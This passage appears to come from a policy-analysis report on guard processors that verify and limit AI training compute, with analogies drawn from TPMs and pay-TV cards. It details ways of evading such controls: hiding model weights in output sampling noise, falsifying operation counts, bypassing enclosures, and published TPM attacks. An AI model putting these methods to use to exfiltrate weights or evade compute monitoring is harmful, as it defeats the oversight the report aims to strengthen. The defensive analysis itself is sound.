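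*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to inspect encrypted traffic without requiring the owner to hand over the keys in advance. A device placed where the data centre connects to the outside world hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. If the traffic is encrypted, the device hashes the ciphertext and the owner stores the session keys. The verifier can later choose some hashes and require the owner to submit the matching data and keys to a secure facility for checking. If the owner has misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records has a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

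Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre so that each side gets its own copy and can check what the other's equipment is sending without trusting the other's processors. Independent observation therefore doesn't necessarily require a guard processor that everyone trusts. But the device covers only traffic with the outside world, and Cankaya and colleagues leave taps on the links between accelerators to later work. It also finds violations after they happen, so it is more useful for verification than for enforcement.

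Even a guard that can read all the traffic may be unable to interpret it. In any of the three arrangements, the owner's software could encrypt its results before sending them, so the guard would need a rule against data it can't interpret. The owner could also hide messages in the small random variations in a language model's output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token, even if the verifier reruns the model. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days.

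A guard on the die can observe more of the accelerator's work than a separate processor can. Baker and colleagues consider on-chip checks the most transparent option, while external devices have to infer what a chip is doing "from the outside". For example, there is no simple way to convert a power reading into a number of operations, because an accelerator may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its computing capacity, and the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation and the clock speed.

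The owner can't easily falsify a power reading without physically modifying something. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several independent sources of data, because an attacker would then have to falsify all of them consistently. A separate guard can provide an independent source, but only if its data doesn't come from the accelerator's own counters.

### Counting operations across three accelerators

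What the guard can observe matters for enforcing a limit on the computation used to train a model. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, guards attach their logs of operations to outgoing data. Each guard first turns its accelerator off long enough to clear the accelerator's memory of earlier results, then creates a new session ID and starts a count at zero.

Suppose three accelerators work on one model. Below, "1: 40" means that accelerator 1 has performed 40 billion operations.

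| Event | Guard 1's log | Guard 2's log | Guard 3's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator 1 performs 40 and sends the result to 2 and 3 | 1: 40 | 1: 40 | 1: 40 |
| Accelerator 2 performs 30, and accelerator 3 performs 20 | 1: 40 | 1: 40, 2: 30 | 1: 40, 3: 20 |
| Accelerator 2 sends its result to 3 | 1: 40 | 1: 40, 2: 30 | 1: 40, 2: 30, 3: 20 |
| Accelerator 1 performs 10 more and sends the result to 3 | 1: 50 | 1: 40, 2: 30 | 1: 50, 2: 30, 3: 20 |

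After the third event, guard 3's log correctly adds up to 90. Guard 3 could not have computed this from totals alone, without separate entries for each source. Before the transfer, guard 2's total was 70 and guard 3's was 60. Adding them gives 130, which counts accelerator 1's work twice, and taking the higher one gives 70, which leaves out accelerator 3's own work.

In the last event, guard 3 receives a count of 50 for accelerator 1, which replaces the earlier 40 and brings the total to 100. If an older message with a count of 40 arrives late, the guard keeps the higher number.

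The log is conservative by design and includes everything accelerator 1 has done in the session, even work for another job. But it can miss work that leads to no message. If several accelerators try to generate a useful training example and only the successful one sends its result, the log omits the others' failed attempts.

The log also needs a margin for work done during a long transfer. For example, the guard might report 45 units of work when the accelerator has done 40, then halt the transfer if the count passes 45. These margins don't build up as data moves around the cluster, because the receiving guards keep the highest count for each source rather than adding successive counts.

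To stop an owner from continuing a half-trained model as a new run, the guard records a hash of any outside data, and an auditor confirms that they inspected the data or saw the same hash some months earlier. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations per run and the required delay is three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or at least 27 months. Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and give 30 months.

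### Where the count relies on the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne assume that each guard has an up-to-date count of its own accelerator's operations. They suggest getting this count from performance counters, the programs sent to the accelerator or its power consumption. If accelerator 1's counter reported only half its work, guard 3's final total would be 75 instead of 100. The error would spread to every guard that received the log, however secure the guards were.

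| Task | Does the guard need readable traffic? | Does it rely on the accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the memory | No | No, if the guard controls the power |
| Counting local operations | Only if it examines the programs | Yes, unless power readings are precise enough |
| Attaching and combining logs | No | Not in A or B; in C, only if the accelerator carries the logs |
| Halting a transfer | No | Only in C |
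| Checking outside data | Yes | No |
| Repeating a sample of calculations | Yes | Yes, for inputs and results that stay in its memory |

Examining the programs doesn't remove the need to trust the accelerator, which might not run them as written. Repeating calculations is a better check, but the guard needs to read the data, which in arrangement C would require a tap or access to the accelerator's memory.

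Guards in arrangement C could still combine their logs without reading any traffic, by exchanging them directly at regular intervals and assuming that every approved connection was in use. Each log would need a margin for work done before the next exchange. This would overcount, since some approved connections might carry nothing, and could stop a legitimate training run early. The local counts would still come mostly from the accelerators.

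Independent observation therefore helps in arrangements A and B but adds fairly little in C, the arrangement closest to existing commercial encryption. A guard on the die would give a more detailed record to a verifier who trusts the accelerator's counters, but one who suspects the accelerator's manufacturer has more reason to want a separate guard.

### A simple model of failure

The other possible benefit is that a separate guard might fail independently of the accelerator. Suppose an owner wants to run a forbidden job, and four things can go wrong:

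- *g* is the chance that the rule logic fails, for example by mistaking the job for a permitted one.
- *r* is the chance that the accelerator's refusal or gating logic fails, so that it works when it should stop.
- *k* is the chance that pairing fails and the accelerator accepts a substitute guard.
- *b* is the chance that the owner gets through the enclosure without disabling the accelerator. If there is no enclosure, *b* = 1.

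Nobody appears to have measured these chances for an AI accelerator, so the numbers below are invented, but they shouldn't all be tiny. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Dedicated security chips also fail. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, which had a high security certification.

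An on-die guard works only if both its rule logic and its gate work. If the failures are independent, the chance of both working is (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*), so:

on-die failure = 1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*)

With an external guard in arrangement B, the owner can fool the rule logic or bypass the guard. To bypass it, the owner has to get through the enclosure and then defeat either refusal or pairing:

external failure = 1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *b*[1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *k*)])

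Let *g* = 0.05, *r* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.02. The on-die guard fails with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%. For the external guard, the chance that refusal or pairing fails is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8%. Without an enclosure, the external guard fails with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.882, or 16.2%. An enclosure that the owner gets through 20% of the time lowers this to 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.118), or 7.2%.

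Without an enclosure, the external guard can't do better than the on-die one for any values of *r* and *k*, as long as *g* is the same. It depends on the same refusal logic and adds pairing, which can also fail. The improvement from 16.2% to 7.2% comes entirely from the enclosure.

In arrangement A, *r* = 1 because the accelerator never refuses anything. With the same enclosure, the failure rate is then 24%. To match the unenclosed on-die guard, the enclosure would have to keep the owner out at least 90% of the time.

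### Changing the assumptions

The comparison between 7.2% and 14.5% is unfair, because an on-die guard can have an enclosure too. If the owner can defeat the gate only by physical attack, enclosing the accelerator reduces the on-die failure rate to 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.1), or 6.9%, slightly below the external guard's 7.2%.

But some attacks on the gate don't require opening the enclosure. The owner might exploit a firmware bug, or install a permissive version that the manufacturer has signed. If all gate failures are of this kind, the enclosure doesn't help the on-die guard, whose failure rate remains 14.5%. The external guard in arrangement B still fails only 7.2% of the time, because even an accelerator that accepts plaintext is wired to its guard, and the owner has to open the enclosure to change the wires.

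This is probably the best argument that a separate guard adds something besides updates and auditing. With a separate guard, a software failure on the accelerator is not enough for a bypass. The argument doesn't apply to arrangement C, where the data links run directly between the accelerators.

| Design | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| On-die, no enclosure | 14.5% |
| External in arrangement B, no enclosure | 16.2% |
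| External in arrangement B, enclosed | 7.2% |
| External in arrangement A, enclosed | 24.0% |
| On-die, enclosed, gate vulnerable only to physical attack | 6.9% |
| On-die, enclosed, gate vulnerable only to software attack | 14.5% |

A sturdier gate leaves less for the separate guard to add. If a fixed circuit reduced *r* to 0.01, the on-die guard would fail about 6% of the time without any enclosure, compared with 5.6% for the enclosed external guard. Most of the remaining risk in both designs is the 5% chance that the rule logic fails, so better auditing could then matter more. Even with the original *r* of 0.1 and no enclosure, an external guard with a 3% rule-logic failure rate would roughly match an on-die guard with a 5% rate.

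The assumption of independence also favors the enclosure, because an attacker who can get through an enclosure undetected is probably better than most at attacking chips. If half of these attackers can also defeat refusal or pairing, the external failure rate rises from 7.2% to 14.5%.

It also matters whether these probabilities apply to each chip separately or to the whole design. Suppose an owner tries to bypass the external guards on 10,000 accelerators. If each attempt has an independent 2.36% chance of success (0.2 × 0.118), the owner frees about 236 accelerators. If instead the owner has a 2.36% chance of finding a method that works on every chip, the owner will most likely free none but could free all 10,000. The average is the same, but a treaty might survive the loss of 236 accelerators more easily than the loss of 10,000.

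### Using both designs

Ansari recommends a hybrid strategy that assigns different designs to different situations. A single accelerator could also combine both designs, with an on-die guard and an enclosed external guard that can each halt the chip, so the owner would have to defeat both.

Multiplying 14.5% by 7.2% suggests a failure rate of about 1%. This is too optimistic, because both guards rely on the accelerator's gate. Suppose the owner can defeat the gate through software. There are two cases:

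- **The gate fails (10%).** The on-die guard can no longer stop anything, and the accelerator accepts plaintext. The owner still has to fool the external guard or get through the enclosure, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%. This case contributes 2.4%.
- **The gate works (90%).** The owner has to fool the on-die rule logic, which has a 5% chance, and also defeat the external guard, which has a chance of about 5.4%. This case contributes about 0.2%.

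The total is 2.6%, still much better than either design alone. However, this assumes the two guards' rule logic fails independently. If they run the same software and share every flaw, the total rises to 6.9%, hardly better than the enclosed external guard alone. Most of the benefit therefore depends on writing the rule software twice, ideally with separate teams.

Two guards that can each halt the chip will also halt it wrongly more often than one would. For comparison, Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's Llama 3 training run that there is one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. They count all 419 unexpected interruptions in that run, and counting only those that Meta attributed to hardware would give about 74 a day.

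If each guard wrongly halted its accelerator once every 500,000 hours, or 57 years, this cluster would have 9.6 extra stops a day with one guard per accelerator and 19.2 with two. Each stop can interrupt a whole training run. To keep wrongful stops to one a day with two guards per accelerator, each guard would have to average 9.6 million hours, or about 1,100 years, between them. A faulty rule update could be worse, because it might stop every accelerator at once.

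Requiring both guards to agree before halting the chip would prevent most wrongful stops. But the owner would then have to defeat only one of them, and the failure rate would rise to about 19% even if each guard's rule software were written independently.

For verification, the guards don't need to halt anything, because inspectors can investigate a disagreement between two sources of evidence while the accelerator keeps running. Baker and colleagues propose on-chip checks, network taps and analogue sensors as "largely independent" layers of evidence, alongside whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

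Baker and colleagues also suggest a form of licensing in which designated chips belonging to the owner approve the licences, and the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier can then see which accelerators request permission to run, but can't wrongly stop one by refusing a licence. A compromise on enforcement would be to let the on-die gate halt the chip only when a licence expires, while the external guard supplies the evidence for renewing it. This would avoid many sudden stops but, like other schemes based on periodic licences, would react slowly.

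## Security chips that moved onto the main chip in computers and pay television

Nobody appears to have deployed guard processors at scale, so field evidence about separate and built-in security chips must come from other products. Makers of personal computers and pay-television receivers both started with a separate security chip. In both cases, attackers gained access to the connection between that chip and the main chip, and manufacturers moved some or all of the security chip's functions onto the main chip.

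These products are imperfect analogies for the guard because they differ in what they protect, who attacks them and how many are sold. A laptop's security chip protects the owner's data from a thief, while a pay-television card protects a broadcaster's income from its viewers. The card is closer to the guard's situation because the attacker owns the equipment, but neither product has to restrain a state with thousands of chips to convert. Both also sell in huge numbers, so an attacker can practise on cheap samples.

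### Trusted platform modules and the wire to the processor

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security processor that stores keys and keeps a record of the software a computer has started. One common job is to guard the key to an encrypted disk. As the computer starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next and sends it to the TPM, which updates a register:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

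The register returns to zero only when the TPM resets, so a program can't remove itself from the record. If the register's final value matches the one stored with the disk key, the TPM releases the key. Windows 11 uses this check by default without asking for a PIN.

In many computers the TPM is a separate chip that sends the key to the processor over a connection on the motherboard. If that connection isn't encrypted, anyone who attaches the right equipment can read the key. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) puts the cheapest equipment at about $10. Even strong tamper resistance in the TPM doesn't protect the key after it leaves the chip.

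Current TPMs support encrypted sessions but also accept unencrypted commands, so communication is encrypted only if the host starts an encrypted session. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security* describes a kernel that authenticates all its own TPM operations and encrypts those that handle keys.

Encryption alone also leaves active attacks possible. An attacker could move the TPM to another computer and replay the measurements the TPM expects. The Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023), from the industry body behind the TPM standard, addresses this by giving the original host a secret that the other computer doesn't have, stored for instance in the processor. The main chip therefore needs protected key storage before it can use the separate chip safely, much as an accelerator does in arrangement B.

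Werling and colleagues demonstrated an attack that encrypted sessions don't stop. They started a computer with their own software, reset the TPM without resetting the computer, and sent the TPM the measurements of a normal Windows start. The TPM then released the disk key. The attack worked on a laptop and a desktop, took under ten minutes on each, and needed little more than jumper cables. An encrypted session would have protected only the attackers' own communication with the TPM.

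The weakness was already known in 2004 in an earlier version of the TPM. A PIN prevents this attack, and some motherboards may not allow the TPM to be reset separately. Werling and colleagues still conclude that new computers should have the TPM inside the main processor or chipset.

### The same argument in data-centre guidance

A public-review draft from May 2026 comes close to the redundancy argument, though for a different purpose. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) explains how to protect a separate TPM from someone who controls its connection to the main chip. The protection starts with a root of trust inside the main chip's package:

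1. The root of trust measures the first firmware to run and derives a key that depends on the measurement. Different firmware gets a different key.
2. The firmware reads the TPM's identity and records it in the root of trust, so an attacker can't secretly substitute another TPM.
3. The firmware uses its key to open an encrypted session with the TPM.
4. If a command goes missing or arrives altered, the host software gives up its access to the key until the next restart.
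5. A remote verifier checks the evidence from both chips and decides whether they belong together.

Once the main chip can do all this, it can also keep the measurements itself. The draft prefers this because nobody can intercept a record that never leaves the chip package. It keeps the separate TPM for advanced features that the built-in root of trust may lack.

This supports the step from a trustworthy link to a trustworthy built-in control, at least for keeping records. The support is weaker for enforcement, because the TPM isn't on the main data path and doesn't stop the processor from computing, and the remote verifier makes the final judgement. The draft also excludes attacks that open the chip package, which an accelerator's owner might well attempt.

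The two chips don't need permanent pairing, because the verifier can accept a new combination after a repair. The same approach could avoid some of the trouble with replacing a failed guard, but only in a scheme where somebody checks the combination.

### Pluton and the attacks that remained

Microsoft announced its Pluton security processor in November 2020, and the first PC processors containing it went on sale in 2022. Microsoft (2020) gave attacks on the connection between the main processor and the TPM as a reason for the design. Pluton is on the same chip as the main processor, so the motherboard has no TPM connection to tap.

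Firmware TPMs were an earlier form of integrated TPM. They are software that runs in a protected part of the main chip, such as AMD's built-in security processor. They also avoid the exposed connection, but their security depends on the processor that runs them.

*faulTPM* (2023) describes how researchers broke AMD's version with a voltage glitch. They extracted a secret unique to the chip and used it to decrypt everything the TPM had stored. The equipment cost under $200, and with practice the attack took two to three hours on a new device.

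The secret is permanent, so an attacker who extracts it once can return later and read the TPM's new contents without extracting it again. A software update couldn't fix the flaw, because the fix required changes to the chip's circuits or its read-only start-up code, which AMD could make only in a later generation of chips.

Attacking 10,000 chips at three hours each would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 person-years. Accelerators could be much harder to attack, but a physical attack that has to be repeated on every chip isn't necessarily beyond a state's means.

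A newer attack uses a connection that integration did not remove, the one to the flash memory chip on the motherboard. *Hello Again* (Seifert, 2026) reports that firmware TPMs store their changing data there, including the count of wrong PINs, and that restoring an old copy of the data resets the count. Newer flash chips have counters meant to prevent this, but Seifert found flaws in one leading supplier's chips and in how AMD's processors check the counters. The attack affects TPMs from AMD and Intel, and also Pluton.

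A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, so finding it at one guess every ten minutes takes up to 69 days. Seifert reduced this to 40 hours. For a six-digit PIN protecting an encrypted disk, the worst case fell from 19 years to 20 days.

*AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that computers with the faulty flash chips need new hardware, while fixing the AMD flaw probably requires a motherboard firmware update.

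A guard on an accelerator's die could easily have the same problem. If it keeps its firmware version or its record of used licences in memory outside the die, an owner may be able to restore an earlier state. The embedded off-switch is less vulnerable to this because it keeps no record of used licences.

Some flaws have little to do with where the TPM is. Werling and colleagues cite a timing weakness that exposed secret keys in both Intel's firmware TPM and separate TPMs from STMicroelectronics. Both companies fixed it with updates. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* concerns a 2026 flaw in reference code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes for TPM makers. AMD believes its firmware TPMs have the flaw.

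### Why separate TPMs are still on sale

An attacker who extracts the secrets from AMD's firmware TPM can guess PINs as fast as their computer allows. *faulTPM* estimates that a typical four-digit PIN would then last half a second, compared with 3.5 days on a separate TPM that still limits guesses. The estimate accounts for people choosing predictable PINs. A separate TPM used with a PIN can therefore be safer than a compromised integrated one, even though the separate chip's connection is easier to reach.

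Separate TPMs generally have stronger tamper resistance, and independent laboratories evaluate many of them under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most high-security environments require a separate hardware TPM. Computer makers can also buy a separate TPM from a company other than the processor supplier. One of the two machines that Werling and colleagues attacked had its TPM on a plug-in module, which the owner could replace without buying another processor.

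Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* takes no position on which kind of TPM is best. Microsoft (2022) let computer makers use Pluton as the TPM, use it for other security tasks, or ship it switched off.

In October 2026 Microsoft partly withdrew Pluton from its role as a TPM. According to its notice, reproduced in the forum post *Microsoft Pluton 2026 silicon no longer serves as TPM*, new AMD and Qualcomm chips from 2026 onwards, as well as Intel platforms, will use either the chip company's firmware TPM or a separate one. Pluton stays in the processors for other work, and Microsoft will continue to support older machines that use it as their TPM. WinFuture's *Neue Windows-Hardware* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave no reason, so the change isn't evidence that Pluton failed. A firmware TPM is also integrated into the main chip, so the change isn't a general return to separate chips either.

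Integration did make central updates possible, but the companies involved still had to agree on who would provide them. For older TPMs, Microsoft's *Update Your Security Processor (TPM) Firmware* sends most customers to their computer's maker for fixes. Pluton was supposed to end this scattered system by getting its firmware through Windows Update. On the new chips, responsibility for TPM firmware goes back to the chip companies and TPM suppliers, so Microsoft loses some of that advantage.

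Auditing became only partly easier. Microsoft built newer Pluton firmware on Tock, an open-source operating system, and contributed some of its changes to the project. But each processor company makes its own version of the hardware, and heise online's *Microsoft security controller Pluton is also coming to Intel Core* says there is no complete public documentation. Outsiders can read some of the code but can't easily check the circuits, as is usual when an open component is built into a closed chip.

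### Pay-television cards and paired receivers

Pay television divides the work much as arrangement C does. The broadcaster scrambles a channel with a short key called a control word, which typically changes about every ten seconds. It encrypts the control word and sends it along with the programme. A smart card in the receiver decrypts the control word if the viewer has paid, then passes it to the receiver's main chip, which unscrambles the video. The card handles only keys and permissions, so it can be slow and cheap.

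Early cards sent control words to the receiver unencrypted. Viewers could copy them without breaking the card's security and send them over the internet to other people's receivers, a practice called card sharing. Sending a 64-bit control word every ten seconds takes less than one byte per second, so one paid subscription could supply many households.

Broadcasters responded by pairing cards with receivers. A paired card encrypts each control word with a key that only its receiver has. Early versions kept that key in the receiver's ordinary memory, where software might read it. Later versions put it in the main chip, which uses a series of decryption steps called a key ladder. A permanent key in the chip decrypts a second key, which decrypts the control word or another key below it. The control word goes straight to the unscrambling circuit, so the receiver's software cannot read it.

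Pairing worked even though a pirate receiver would accept an unencrypted control word, because the paired card didn't supply one. The card could enforce payment because it controlled access to something the viewer couldn't produce. An accelerator owner training a new model doesn't depend on the guard in this way, so pay television is better evidence for encrypting finished model weights than for making chips refuse unencrypted data.

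This approach is weak because every viewer of a channel needs the same control word. An attacker who extracts it from one receiver can still send it to everyone else, regardless of how their receivers are paired. In 2012 the Polish company Security Explorations showed that flaws in some STMicroelectronics receiver chips exposed control words that pairing should have protected. A broadcaster can cut off the leaking receiver only after finding it. Pirates can also copy and stream the unscrambled video, which neither pairing nor a better chip prevents.

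### Cardless receivers and what happens after a breach

Once the main chip held the keys and the key ladder, the card only had to check what the viewer had paid for. Cardless systems move this check into a protected part of the receiver's chip, which removes the card, its reader and the exposed contacts between them. The broadcaster can update the software over the air or through an internet connection.

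Cards had an advantage when the flaw was in the card itself, because a broadcaster could replace the card and keep the receiver. In January 2001 the American broadcaster DirecTV sent out a signal that disabled a large number of pirated cards, and it later replaced that generation of cards altogether. Suppose a broadcaster has ten million subscribers, and it costs $5 to make and post a card but $80 to replace a receiver. New cards would cost $50 million, compared with $800 million for new receivers. These prices are illustrative, but the difference would often decide whether a broadcaster could afford a permanent fix.

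| What has failed | With a paired card | Without a card |
|---|---|---|
| Software that checks subscriptions | Update or replace the card | Update the receiver |
| Permanent circuits that run this software | Replace the card | Replace the receiver |
| Permanent keys in the receiver's chip | Replace the receiver | Replace the receiver |
| The method of scrambling the video | Usually replace the receiver | Usually replace the receiver |

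Pairing reduced the advantage of a replaceable card because it had already moved some of the important secrets into the receiver. A new card can't repair a leaked receiver key or change the scrambling method, which is built into the receiver's circuits. Broadcasters also had to replace receivers too old to support pairing or leave them less well protected.

Replacing the cards also takes time. A broadcaster has to keep the old cards working until honest subscribers receive new ones, and pirates can use the old system until then. After that, the broadcaster can force the change by sending control words that only the new cards can decrypt. A regulator can't force an accelerator owner to switch to a new guard in the same way unless the accelerator stops working without it.

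Replaceable modules also gave customers and operators more choice of supplier. From July 2007, US regulators required cable companies to use separate security modules in the new receivers they leased, mainly so that customers could buy receivers from other manufacturers. The modules, called CableCARDs, unscrambled programmes and re-encrypted the protected ones for the link to an approved receiver, rather like arrangement B. A 2014 law ended the requirement in December 2015.

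Building security into the main chip doesn't have to lock a pay-television operator into one security supplier. In 2010 ETSI, a European standards body, published a key-ladder specification that lets one receiver chip work with different companies' security systems. An operator could then change supplier without replacing every receiver, provided the chip had the standard ladder and the new supplier could get the necessary keys.

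Neither cards nor cardless systems were easy to audit publicly. Security companies traditionally kept their card designs secret, and broadcasters relied on confidential evaluations. In cardless systems, the security company also has to approve the protected circuits in another manufacturer's chip. An outside auditor could once buy a card and examine it separately, but now has to find the same functions inside a much larger chip.
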